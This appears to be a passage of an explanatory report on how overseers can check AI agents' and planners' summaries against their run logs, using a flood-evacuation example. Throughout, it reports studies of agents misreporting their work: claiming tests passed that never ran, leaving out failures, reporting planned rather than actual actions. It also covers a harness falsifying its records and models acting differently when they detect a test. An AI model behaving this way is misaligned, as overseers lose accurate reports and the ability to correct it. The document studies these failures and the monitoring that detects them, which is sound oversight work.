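The 339 claims are all ones that a user noticed, so errors that are hard to spot are probably more common than this sample suggests. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail at delegated work, including misrepresenting their own actions. Participants thought the failures they rated as more severe were harder to notice.

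### How much of the work a report mentions

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied this in 5,851 sessions from the same collection, with 355,942 recorded actions. They measured omission, recoverability and drift towards the plan.

To measure omission, they matched each claim in an agent's final report to at most one action in the log and counted the actions left over. On average, 90.6 per cent of the actions had no matching claim.

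To measure recoverability, researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They compared this list with the log using the F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of real actions that are on the list. A perfect list scores 1, and the average was 0.20.

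Both results depend heavily on length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. If each claim matches one action, four claims can cover at most 7 per cent of the session. A list of four correct actions would have an F1 score of only 0.13. A completely honest report of ordinary length would therefore do badly on both measures. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that length accounts for part of the omission.

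Their measure of drift says more about accuracy. It compares the sequence of action types in the report, $R$, with the sequences in the agent's stated plan, $P$, and in the log, $L$:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

$\text{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, and $|R|$ is the number of actions in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file without running the tests, but reports that it did all three. The whole report matches the plan and two thirds of it matches the log, so the drift is one third.

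The median drift over 2,327 sessions was zero, but drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The formula itself produces part of this rise. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so drift can't be above zero. The sessions in which agents departed furthest from their plans give better evidence. Typical drift in those sessions was positive, which is impossible for a report that only lists actions from the log in order. A planner that meant to simulate Plan B 10,000 times but stopped after 2,000 might likewise report the planned number.

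Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but this part failed its validation. Where simple rules couldn't match a claim to an action, a language model judged whether the log supported it. A human coder who hadn't seen the model's verdicts judged 99 of these claims and agreed with the model on only 55. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted 67 per cent of the claims and the human 36 per cent. For example, the human rejected "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched through the test files but never run them.

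The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of all claims were unsupported. An overseer who uses one language model to check another's summary could have the same problem, because the checker may accept the summary's claims too readily.

### When is it right to leave out most of the work?

On the page for the evacuation plans, the claim "nobody in 8,200 runs" covers all 8,200 of them. The omission measure would miss this if it matched each claim to only one run. The page makes fewer than 20 claims about 20,000 runs, so its omission would be at least 99.9 per cent, far worse than that of any of these reports.

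An omission matters if the missing part would change what the reader expects or decides. A coding agent can leave out 40 files that it read and didn't change, but it should mention a failed test. About 0.3 per cent of the actions in the sessions matched patterns for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting whole folders. A report that mentioned only those actions could score worse on omissions than one that listed ten routine edits, and still be more useful to the developer.

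Length alone is also a poor warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

A planner's summary is worth checking for mention of scenarios it skipped, runs it threw away and changes to its goal. Suppose the bridge closes early in 300 of Plan A's 10,000 runs, and the planner drops 200 of those 300 because a fault in the program made them crash. The remaining 9,800 runs contain only 100 early closures, and the average number of people stranded falls from 66 to 27. The fire chief, who wants the lowest average, would switch to Plan A if the summary didn't mention the dropped runs.

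### Detecting false reports automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that compares a report with the record of the work. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the kinds of error they had found. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the reports they had already checked by hand. It caught 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. When they just asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent and 79 per cent of its flags were correct, so telling a checker what to look for apparently helps a great deal.

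That is much better than the checker that failed Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's validation, although the two tests used different claims and instructions. FaithDetector still missed about one bad claim in eight. Some of its false alarms came from being too strict. In one case, an agent said that installing software packages had created a file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed.

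Another approach is to examine a model's internal activations while it works. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded these activations in three small open models during tasks, some of which were impossible because a file was missing or a source was unavailable. They trained a simple classifier on the activations to predict whether the agent would falsely report success. In randomly chosen pairs of one false and one honest report, the classifier assigned the false one a higher risk 91 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Language models that judged the reports from outside reached 84 per cent at best.

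The classifier may partly be detecting impossible tasks. All the false reports came from those tasks, while many of the honest reports came from tasks the agent could complete. When Xu and colleagues removed the activations from the first step, before the agent had done anything, the classifier became less accurate for all three models. Those activations can only reflect the task and the instructions, so the classifier seems to have learned which tasks tend to end in false reports. That could still be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the model knew its report was false.

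When the risk was high, Xu and colleagues had the agent review its evidence and correct its report. They tried this on two of the models, both with and without an instruction to report failures honestly. The table gives the share of false reports in each case.

| Instructions | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Told not to give up | 57.9% | 80.9% |
| Told not to give up, with correction | 18.4% | 19.7% |
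| Told to report failures honestly | 37.7% | 33.1% |
| Told to report failures honestly, with correction | 14.0% | 9.8% |

The classifier needs access to the model's internals, which an overseer using a commercial AI system usually won't have. The honesty instruction works without that access and more than halved one model's false reports, so a planner's operators should probably use such an instruction even if they can also use the classifier.

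### Explaining a tree search from its record

When a planner uses tree search, a separate program can read the saved tree and explain the choice, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the planner's own account. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents an explainer of this kind for dispatchers who assign passengers to shared buses. The explainer answers questions about whether the recommended plan meets a requirement, why the planner didn't choose a particular alternative, and what a longer search of that alternative would find.

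The program turns each question into a logical formula. For "Will the passenger arrive on time?", the formula is

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

where $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated arrival time, $t_d$ the time the passenger asked for and $t_a$ the delay allowed. $AG$ means that the condition must hold at every point on every path through the tree. The program checks the formula at each node and puts the results into a ready-made text. For the third type of question, it first extends the search from the alternative.

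In a sample answer based on about 150 simulated futures, the passenger might arrive 19 to 27 minutes late, with an average of 23, and would miss the requested time in about 10 per cent of cases. Because the program fills in the numbers itself, it can't miscopy them, but a dispatcher could still misunderstand them, since the average of 23 minutes covers only the late arrivals. If the true chance of being late were 10 per cent, the average delay over all trips would be 2.3 minutes.

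The 10 per cent is the share of the tree's nodes that break the rule, not a probability. Suppose a tree for Plan A has one node for each of its three outcomes, and the rule is that no more than 100 people may be stranded. One of the three nodes breaks the rule, so the explainer would report 33 per cent, even though only 3 per cent of the runs break it.

An and colleagues asked 82 people to compare these texts with a map and with a diagram of the search tree. The texts got the highest ratings for being understandable, satisfying and complete, and for helping people assess the planner's reliability. But the survey didn't test whether participants had understood the plan correctly. Participants rated the statement that the explanation "says how accurate the planning algorithm is" about 4 out of 5. The sample answers contain only results from the search, with no comparison to real trips, so some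 participants may have mistaken detail for evidence of accuracy.

An explainer can also report the record correctly but confuse readers by leaving out the number of runs. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents an explainer for board games. In one example, it reports that the chosen move has a 54.91 per cent chance of winning and that 95 other moves had higher estimates, the best of them by 45.09 percentage points. That would make the best alternative a certain win, so a reader might wonder why the program didn't choose it. The search used 1,111 of its 4,671 runs on the chosen move and an average of about 16 on each of the other 220, few enough that a move could win every time by luck.

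Lu and colleagues' explainer, which described the agent on slippery ice, uses a language model instead of formulas and ready-made texts. It has five components:

1. A recorder saves the search tree.
2. A language model works out what the user is asking and which part of the tree the question concerns.
3. A detector checks whether the tree holds enough evidence for an answer.
4. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node.
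5. The language model writes the answer.

Lu and colleagues tested it on 21 questions. The language model identified the type of question correctly in 18 cases, but the action the user was asking about in only 15. The detector made the right decision every time, although it relied on fixed rules with a person involved. Lu and colleagues checked each final answer for the agent's chosen action, the risk and the action in the question. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed all three checks.

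Some of these counts differ between the paper's text and its table. The number of answers that mentioned the agent's action is 15 in the text and 16 in the table, and the number that mentioned the user's is 16 of 18 in the text and 19 of 19 in the table. A more serious problem is that the checks test only whether an answer mentions the risk, not whether it gives the right figure.

The sample answer gives 34.1 per cent as the "high" risk that led the agent to reject moving down, but later lists that risk as 78.4 per cent and the risk of the chosen step to the left as 58.4 per cent. The explanation makes sense only with the second figure, because at 34.1 per cent moving down would have been safer than moving left. A reader who stopped after the first figure would have good reason to think that the planner had made a mistake.

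Lu and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an older model, and a newer one would probably make fewer errors of this kind. But an overseer doesn't need to depend on the model being more accurate. A language model can interpret the question and choose the wording, while ordinary software inserts each figure from the record, along with what it measures and how many runs it is based on.

### Summaries of many documents

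A planner's runs may also produce text, such as an account of each simulated night, and a language model might then have to summarise thousands of accounts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that such models underrepresent minority opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a summary represented an opinion, the opinions of people who thought they were in a minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about AI.

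These gaps are small compared with the models' overall scores of around 0.6. The scoring program also agreed only moderately with human judges, with a correlation of about 0.48. But group size doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because the difference shrank to 0.002 or less when the researchers compared randomly chosen groups instead.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual reasoning. One person, for example, liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too. The two groups overlapped little, because people often didn't realise that their reasoning was unusual. A summary of runs could lose information in the same way. If 40 people miss the bridge because of traffic in most bad runs, and because a siren fails in a few, the summary might mention only the traffic.

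The quality of the summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. If the same is true for simulated runs, giving the language model more text may not help, and it would be better to have a program count the outcomes and their causes in all 10,000 runs and give the model those counts with a few examples.

Counts may also make the summary fairer. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) found that language models, especially larger ones, summarised opinions more fairly when the instructions framed the task in terms of frequencies. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that this kind of approach works less consistently in smaller models, which may struggle to extract the frequencies from the text. A planner's run log already contains such frequencies.

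The log also makes this kind of bias easier to measure. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) notes that existing collections of news articles for testing summaries have no labels for political orientation, so researchers can't systematically check whether a summary covers each side fairly. By contrast, the log records how many people were stranded in each simulated run, so an overseer can compare the share of runs that went badly with the share of the summary that covers them.

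There is less evidence on whether language models draw overly broad conclusions. SciConBench tests agents on about 9,110 scientific questions and compares their conclusions with experts' conclusions. The best agent in the original paper scored 0.337 out of 1 on a combined measure of correctness and completeness. Newer agents may do better, and a low score can result from missing facts as well as overly broad claims.

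Yang and colleagues' cases are more direct evidence. In 21 per cent of the claims they classified, the agent had promised that software would work under a condition the software didn't handle. One agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every security finding, but the search page still requested 100 at a time. A planner would make the same kind of mistake if its summary said that Plan A never strands more than 40 people and left out "as long as the bridge stays open".

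## How can an overseer check a summary against the runs?

Suppose the planner gives the overseer this summary of the two evacuation plans:

> In 10,000 simulated runs, Plan A got everyone out in 82 per cent of runs and left no more than 40 people stranded in 97 per cent. Plan B left people stranded in every run.

Every statement in the summary is true, but a fire chief who reads it will probably approve the plan that strands more people on average. The overseer can run six checks on the summary. Their order matters because most of the later checks depend on an unaltered run log.

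### 1. Secure the run log

An overseer can't use a run log to check a summary if the planner can edit the log after deciding what to say. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Dang explains in *Secure Hash Standard*, a US government specification, that a hash shows whether a message has changed since the hash was computed. If the planner changed one 2,000 in the log to 200, the log's fingerprint would no longer match the original one.

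The simulator should write the log, and the overseer should receive the log's fingerprint before the planner starts on the summary. The fingerprint should also cover the plan, the simulator's code, the list of scenarios and the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine each run's random draws). If the planner changes the plan after the runs, the new plan's fingerprint won't match.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe K-Veritas, a tool they built that does much of this for computer experiments. A researcher puts the tool's name in front of the usual command. K-Veritas fingerprints the code before and after the run, records what the program prints, and sends a 64-character fingerprint to an outside service, which signs it. It also counts every run, including those that failed or stopped early, so a planner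 couldn't hide that it had dropped 200 crashed runs. Keita and Homan acknowledge that the tool can't detect runs made without it or a computer whose operating system has been tampered with.

A fingerprint also can't show that the log was true when the simulator or planner wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with coding agents in *Hearsay*. The harness, the software that runs an agent, normally writes the record of what the agent did. Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the language model in half of them and adding a sentence the model never wrote in the other half. The harness also fingerprinted the falsified records, and the fingerprints passed verification in all 28 runs. A separate program had recorded the messages between the harness and the model, and comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsifications.

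Comparing a record with a second one is a much better check than reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and mixed them with the originals. The best language model detected 49 per cent of the changes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent. In a later test, a program compared each record with a second one, using rules the researchers had fixed before the runs, and found 64 of 66 changes. Its check for invented material raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Its check for missing material correctly flagged 15 of those 84, because a widely used harness had left out some of the model's commands on its own.

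For the evacuation, a small program between the planner and the simulator could record every plan that goes in and every result that comes out. The overseer's staff would then compare this record with the planner's log, looking for results missing from the log and for results that the simulator never produced. Each entry should match exactly one entry in the other record, because a planner could otherwise copy one successful run 300 times. When Dai and colleagues asked a language model to slip false entries past their check, the model succeeded by repeating genuine sentences.

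The second record takes up about as much storage as the first, but somebody other than the planner's operators must keep it, which is harder to arrange. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, if the operator runs the log, readers still have to trust the operator. The law may not help because, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

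A secure log lets the overseer rely on its contents, but it doesn't correct the misleading summary of Plan A, because the planner didn't alter any runs.

### 2. Turn each claim into a query

A query is a precise question that a program can answer from the log, such as how many runs of Plan A stranded nobody. Before anyone can write one, the claim has to be specific enough. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists what a claim about an AI agent must specify:

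- the policy in question and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

For the evacuation, the policy would correspond to the plan, and the actions and period would correspond to a set of runs. "Plan A is safe" can't be checked because it specifies none of these. To check "Plan A rarely goes badly wrong", the overseer needs at least a threshold for how many stranded people count as "badly wrong", and should set it before seeing the results.

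These are the queries for the misleading summary.

| Claim | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The planner simulated Plan A 10,000 times | Count all runs of Plan A | 10,000 |
| Plan A got everyone out 82 per cent of the time | Count runs of Plan A with 0 stranded | 8,200 |
| Plan A left no more than 40 stranded 97 per cent of the time | Count runs of Plan A with 40 or fewer stranded | 9,700 |
| Plan B left people stranded in every run | Count runs of Plan B with 0 stranded | 0 |

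Every claim passes. These queries can catch wrong numbers but not omissions, because each one checks a claim that the summary makes. The overseer therefore also needs a fixed list of queries to run on every plan, regardless of what its summary includes. A query for the largest number of people stranded, and how often that happened, would return 2,000 people and 300 runs.

Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A single run that strands 2,000 people contradicts the claim that Plan A never strands more than 40, even if half the log is missing. Supporting the claim is harder, because the overseer must know that the log includes every run. If the log doesn't record which scenario each run used, the claim that all 240 scenarios were tested is undecidable. Zhao recommends that the auditor then name the record that would have settled it.

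An overseer can check the log for missing runs by comparing the number of entries with the number of runs the simulator started. Colorado counties do the same with vote records. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), most counties check their electronic vote records against paper ballots. Before the audit starts, a county must confirm that it has as many electronic records as there are ballots in an inventory it keeps independently of the voting system.

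The queries take seconds. A language model can write them, but the overseer should see each one beside the claim it tests. If the model wrote "fewer than 40" instead of "40 or fewer", the third answer in the table would drop from 9,700 to 8,200, and a true claim would look false.

### 3. Replay runs drawn at random

A query can only use what the simulator recorded. Suppose the log counts people stranded at the bridge but not people who never left home. Every query about stranded people would then give a wrong answer, with no sign of the error. To find a mistake like this, the overseer can replay some runs by simulating them again with the same random numbers and watching what happens. A replay also shows whether the simulator actually produces the logged result.

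The planner must not be able to predict which runs the overseer will replay. Colorado's election rules again offer a model. Counties upload their fingerprinted vote records on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, officials hold a public meeting where people roll ten-sided dice to produce a number of at least 20 digits. A program uses that number to choose the ballots, so nobody can predict the choice but anyone can reproduce it. Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes the most recent such meeting after a November coordinated election. The Department also reports that the audits, which began in 2017, have never found a discrepancy caused by a fault in the voting system. This is reassuring about the machines, but it also means there is no real example of the audit catching a faulty one.

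If a failure happens in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ random replays include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the early bridge closures, $p$ is 0.03. Twenty replays have a 46 per cent chance of including a closure, and an overseer needs 99 replays to reach 95 per cent.

The same formula shows what an overseer can conclude from seeing no failures. If a failure happened in more than a share $p$ of runs, $n$ replays would miss it with a probability below $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives approximately

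$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An overseer who sees no failures in n replays can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). That limit is 15 per cent after 20 replays and 1 per cent after 300. The rule also applies to the whole log, so a disaster that never happens in 10,000 runs could still have a probability of up to about 3 in 10,000 in the simulator.

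### How many replays are enough?

The number of replays should depend on how close the decision is. Colorado's election audits work this way. Officials examine more ballots when the race is close, and they continue until they meet a risk limit or have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest acceptable chance that the audit will fail to catch and correct a wrong result. For statewide contests checked against electronic records, it can be no more than 5 per cent.

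The fire chief compares averages, so someone falsifying the log would have to hide at least 66 of Plan A's 300 early closures to make Plan A look better than Plan B. If they recorded those 66 runs as leaving nobody stranded, the overseer would need to replay about 450 randomly chosen runs for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry. At ten minutes a run, that takes 75 hours on one computer. But if a run takes only a second, the overseer can replay all 10,000 in under three hours instead of sampling.

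If the log is accurate, sampling by severity is much quicker than sampling every run with equal probability. The overseer draws each run with a probability proportional to the number of people stranded in it. Early closures account for 91 per cent of the people Plan A strands, so one draw has a 91 per cent chance of picking a run with an early closure, and two draws have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one. An overseer given the misleading summary would almost certainly find out about the bridge within two replays.

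Sampling by severity relies on the log, so it will never select a disaster that was recorded as a success, though random sampling might. The overseer should use both methods and see how common each kind of run is, since a handful of severe runs makes any plan look bad.

An overseer may also want to change a run, perhaps by adding boats, and see whether the result improves. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, made changes like this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. They found that reloading or editing a saved game could alter the random numbers that followed, so some of the difference between an edited game and the original was luck. To allow for this, they compared each edited game with an unedited one restarted from the same point, and also made "placebo" edits that should have had little or no relevant effect. An overseer who adds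 boats to run 4,127 needs the same kind of comparison, preferably across many runs.

### 4. Test what a reader can predict

The misleading summary passes every fact-check, so the overseer also needs to test what readers conclude from it. The overseer can give someone only the summary, ask them to predict runs they haven't seen, and compare their predictions with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich ran a similar test in which a language model reconstructed coding agents' actions from the agents' reports.

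SelfReflect, the metric by Kirchhof and colleagues, is a more developed test of this kind. It scores a summary of a language model's varying answers to a question, as follows:

1. The model answers the question 50 times. The summary under test is supposed to describe these answers.
2. The model answers it another 50 times, to provide fresh examples.
3. The program hides one word in a fresh answer.
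4. A second language model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice. It sees the rest of the answer both times, but once it also sees the summary and once it sees the first 50 answers instead. Each prediction is a list of possible words with their probabilities.
5. The program measures the Wasserstein distance between the two lists, meaning how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
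6. It repeats this for every word except very common ones, and averages the distances.

In symbols, the score is the average of

$$W\big(P(B_i \mid S, B_{-i}),\; P(B_i \mid A, B_{-i})\big)$$

where $B_i$ is the hidden word, $B_{-i}$ the rest of the fresh answer, $S$ the summary, $A$ the first 50 answers and $W$ the Wasserstein distance. A lower score is better. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the two predictions agree for every hidden word, the summary has the property of predictive sufficiency: a reader can forecast the next answer as well from the summary as from all the earlier answers.

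Suppose a fresh answer is "The main city of France is Paris", and the program hides "Paris". A judge that has read the 50 answers might give Paris a probability of 75 per cent, Toulouse 15 and Marseille 10. A judge that has read a summary mentioning only Paris might give Paris 100 per cent. If every pair of different words is a distance of 1 apart, the distance between the two judges' predictions is 0.25, because a quarter of the probability has to move from Toulouse and Marseille to Paris.

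Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether SelfReflect rates good summaries above worse ones. For comparison, they asked a language model to rate the summaries directly. The table gives the share of cases in which each method rated the better summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | SelfReflect | Language model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Contains false statements | 99.8% | 99.0% |
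| Complete | True but leaves things out | 94.2% | 47.9% |
| Says which answer is most likely and names the others | Gives only the most likely answer | 95.0% | 24.8% |
| Says which answer is most likely and names the others | Lists the answers without saying which is likely | 74.4% | 33.9% |
| Gives a percentage for each answer | Lists the answers without saying which is likely | 83.5% | 38.0% |

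The language model was excellent at detecting falsehoods but no better than chance at detecting omissions, which are the only flaws in the summary of Plan A. The model was small, and a current one would probably do better. But an overseer shouldn't assume that a model that can detect false statements can also detect omissions.

SelfReflect agreed with human judgements nearly as well as people agreed with each other (0.69 versus 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was less reliable for exact percentages. In a multiple-choice test, the language model's direct ratings ranked summaries of individual questions more accurately than SelfReflect did. The two methods did equally well when averaged over 1,000 questions, so SelfReflect may be better for comparing ways of writing summaries than for judging a single summary. Scoring 1,000 questions took 67 minutes on eight data-centre graphics chips,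 or about four seconds a question.

### Why a model should look at the runs first

Kirchhof and colleagues also used SelfReflect to test whether 16 language models could describe the range of answers they would give. Asking a model to list all the answers it considered possible, or to reason about them first, didn't reliably produce a better summary than its single standard answer. On a scale in thousandths, where lower is better, one large model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 91 for its standard answer, 94 when asked to summarise the possibilities and 96 when it reasoned first. For 36 per cent of questions, its reasoned summary suggested several possible answers even though its actual answers all agreed.

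The same model scored 84 when it produced 20 answers and then summarised them. This method beat the standard answer for 15 of the 16 models and made no difference for the smallest. People who summarised the Qwen model's answers did about as well as the model did. Four models trained to reason at length showed the same pattern.

These models are now old, and newer ones may assess themselves more accurately. Even so, a planner's operators should never ask a language model to describe from memory how a plan usually turns out.

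### Adapting SelfReflect to plans

To use SelfReflect for a plan, the overseer would have to ask the reader to predict a hidden entry in a run instead of a hidden word. The entry could be the number of people stranded, or whether the bridge closed early.

SelfReflect gives its judge 50 answers to represent the distribution, but 50 runs of Plan A have a 22 per cent chance of containing no early closure. In that case, a summary that ignored the bridge could get a perfect score. The overseer can avoid this by comparing the reader's predictions with counts from several thousand runs that the writer of the summary hasn't seen.

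The distance should also be in numbers of people. Suppose someone reads the misleading summary and has to predict 100 runs of Plan A. They might expect 82 with nobody stranded, 15 with 20 people and 3 with 100 people. The Wasserstein distance between this prediction and the log is

$$0.15 \times 20 + 0.03 \times 1{,}900 = 60 \text{ people per run}$$

Almost all of the distance comes from the bridge. If every wrong number counted the same, as different words do in the Paris example, harmlessly confusing 20 with 40 would count five times as much as confusing 100 with 2,000. A reader who saw the three counts from the log would have a distance of about zero.

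SelfReflect takes no account of length, so the overseer should limit every summary to a page before comparing scores.

The test's results depend on who reads the summary. A language model can take the test thousands of times, but it may understand the summary differently from a fire chief. Five or six people from the fire service could take it in 15 minutes, and their mistakes would show which sentence misled them. A language model may be a poor substitute for them if the overseer also wants to know whether readers can predict the effect of adding boats. Nine of the 11 models that Li and colleagues tested predicted the size of such effects worse than if they had always answered "no change". Comparing a reader who has only the summary with one who has the full counts helps show whether mistakes come from the summary or the reader.

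This check can't catch errors in the log or faults in the summary on subjects the overseer doesn't ask about. If the questions cover only the number of people stranded, a summary that never mentions the bridge can still get full marks.

### 5. Have a second system argue against the plan

The overseer can also give the same log to a second AI system and ask for the strongest case against the recommended plan. For Plan A, it might write:

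> The bridge closed early in 300 of 10,000 runs, stranding 2,000 people each time. These runs account for 91 per cent of the people Plan A stranded. On average, Plan A strands 13 more people than Plan B.

The fire chief would probably change plans after reading this. Unlike the earlier checks, this one doesn't require the overseer to guess what the summary left out. The second system has a strong incentive to look for omissions, and it can search 10,000 runs for failures that the standard queries don't cover. It can also criticise the planner's goal.

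A critic that is rewarded for attacking plans will mislead in the opposite direction. It could describe one freak run in frightening detail, or present Plan B like this:

> Plan B fails in all 10,000 runs, leaving at least 50 people behind each time.

This is as accurate as the planner's summary and just as selective. So the overseer should ask for a case against each plan, at the same length, and require a count beside every run it describes. The overseer should check both sides' claims with the same queries, to avoid having to decide which writer sounds more honest. The two sides may still agree on all the figures but disagree about how bad a rare disaster is. The overseer has to make that judgement, but can at least see what it depends on.

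The second system may miss the same dangers as the planner, especially if both use the same language model. Using a model from another company should reduce this risk, though models trained on similar text may still overlook the same things. Neither system can report a danger that the simulator doesn't include. The second system needs little extra computing, but it gives the overseer twice as much to read, and a nervous overseer may start to reject good plans because it is always possible to argue against them. Experiments with real overseers would have to test whether they make better decisions with two opposing pages than with one balanced page.

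### 6. Plant bad runs and see whether the summary reports them

The last check tests the writer of the summaries rather than a particular summary. The overseer's staff add known failures to a copy of the log, ask for a summary of that copy, and see whether the summary includes them.

Smyth and colleagues carefully tested the defects they planted in their file-review tasks. They confirmed that a model reported each defect when it saw only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they had fixed the files. Without these checks, a model might miss a defect only because it was too obscure for anyone to find.

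For the evacuation, the staff could switch off the warning siren in one district and run the simulator 100 times. Suppose 900 people are stranded in each of these runs. The staff then replace 100 of Plan A's successful runs with the new ones and ask for a new summary. If the planner writes that everyone got out in 81 per cent of runs and that no more than 40 people were stranded in 96 per cent, its figures are again accurate, but it has left out the siren. The overseer can then conclude that leaving out the bridge earlier was probably not an isolated lapse.

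The planted runs should look like the others. A crude insertion could be so obvious that any writer would mention it, or a language model might recognise it as a test and take more care than usual. To check that their altered records weren't obviously fake, Dai and colleagues showed a strong language model each original beside its altered copy. They revised their method five times before the model did no better than chance at picking out the altered copies. Producing the failures with the real simulator avoids much of this difficulty.

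One test is weak evidence because, by the rule of three, a writer that reports 20 planted failures out of 20 could still miss about 15 per cent of failures like them. It could also miss a larger share of other kinds, since people can plant only the failures they have thought of. The staff must keep the altered copy of the log away from the real decision, and they can easily tell it from the genuine log by comparing the two fingerprints.

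Zhao proposes a similar test of the checkers but hasn't carried it out. Someone would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete some entries and sign the shortened log as if it were complete. The test would measure how often the checkers reached the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that was correct. It would also be useful practice for an overseer, because a team that has never found a missing run in a drill may not find one during a flood.

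### Checking a plan when time is short

Much of the work can happen before the river rises. The operators can set up the second record, and the overseer's staff can spend a quiet week planting failures and testing summaries on the fire service. They can also write the standard queries and agree on what counts as a serious failure.

On the night itself, a program can compare fingerprints and run all the queries in less than a minute. The second system can write its case while the overseer watches two runs sampled by severity. Hundreds of random replays will probably have to wait until after the decision, when they can still reveal a faulty log before the next flood. An overseer with time for only one query should ask what happened in the worst runs and how many there were.

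## When is a faithful summary still wrong about the world?

The six checks compare a summary with the runs, but a summary can pass all of them and still give the overseer a wrong idea of what will happen in a real flood. The search may have chosen a skewed set of runs, the winning plan may have won by luck, or the simulator may be wrong or incomplete.

### Runs chosen by a search

Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its runs on options that look promising, so the share of its runs that end badly isn't the probability of a bad ending. For example, a search comparing an evacuation order at eight o'clock with one at ten would spend most of its runs on whichever time looked better.

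| Time of the order | Runs | Runs with people stranded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Ten | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Both together | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The 15 per cent reflects how the search divided its runs. If the order goes out at eight, the overseer needs the figure for that time, which is 10 per cent. But the mayor has to sign the order first. Suppose past floods suggest an even chance that the mayor won't sign until ten, when the chance of stranding people is 60 per cent. The overall chance is then 35 per cent, the average of the two.

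A program can get the same answer by reweighting the runs. It multiplies each run by the real probability of its option and divides by the probability with which the search picked that option. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) uses such weights in an algorithm for large games and notes that the resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Here the early runs get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the late runs get 0.5/0.1, or 5:

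$$\frac{9 \times 0.56 + 6 \times 5}{100} = 0.35$$

Most of that total comes from six runs, so the estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The standard error would have been about 4 points if the search had divided its 100 runs evenly. Weighting the runs cannot correct for an option that the search never tried.

Reweighting also assumes that earlier results didn't influence where the search went next, but in a tree search they do. Suppose an option works half the time, and the search tries it a second time only if the first try succeeds. Its recorded success rate will average 37.5 per cent instead of 50, because when the first try fails, the rate stays at zero with no second try to raise it.

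The recommended plan can also look worse than it is. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) explains that a node's value is typically the average of all the simulations that pass through it. Suppose 100 runs send people over the bridge. In 20 of them the search tries closing a lane, which always fails, and in the other 80 it keeps every lane open and succeeds 72 times. The tree records a 72 per cent success rate for the bridge, although the plan with every lane open succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

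The safest remedy is to fix the whole plan, including its later choices, and then run new simulations of it, sampling everything outside the planner's control according to estimated probabilities. The 10,000 runs of Plan A come from an evaluation like this. A summary should state whether its percentages come from one too. If the planner has only search results, the summary should give the counts for each option and no overall percentage.

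### The luck of the winning plan

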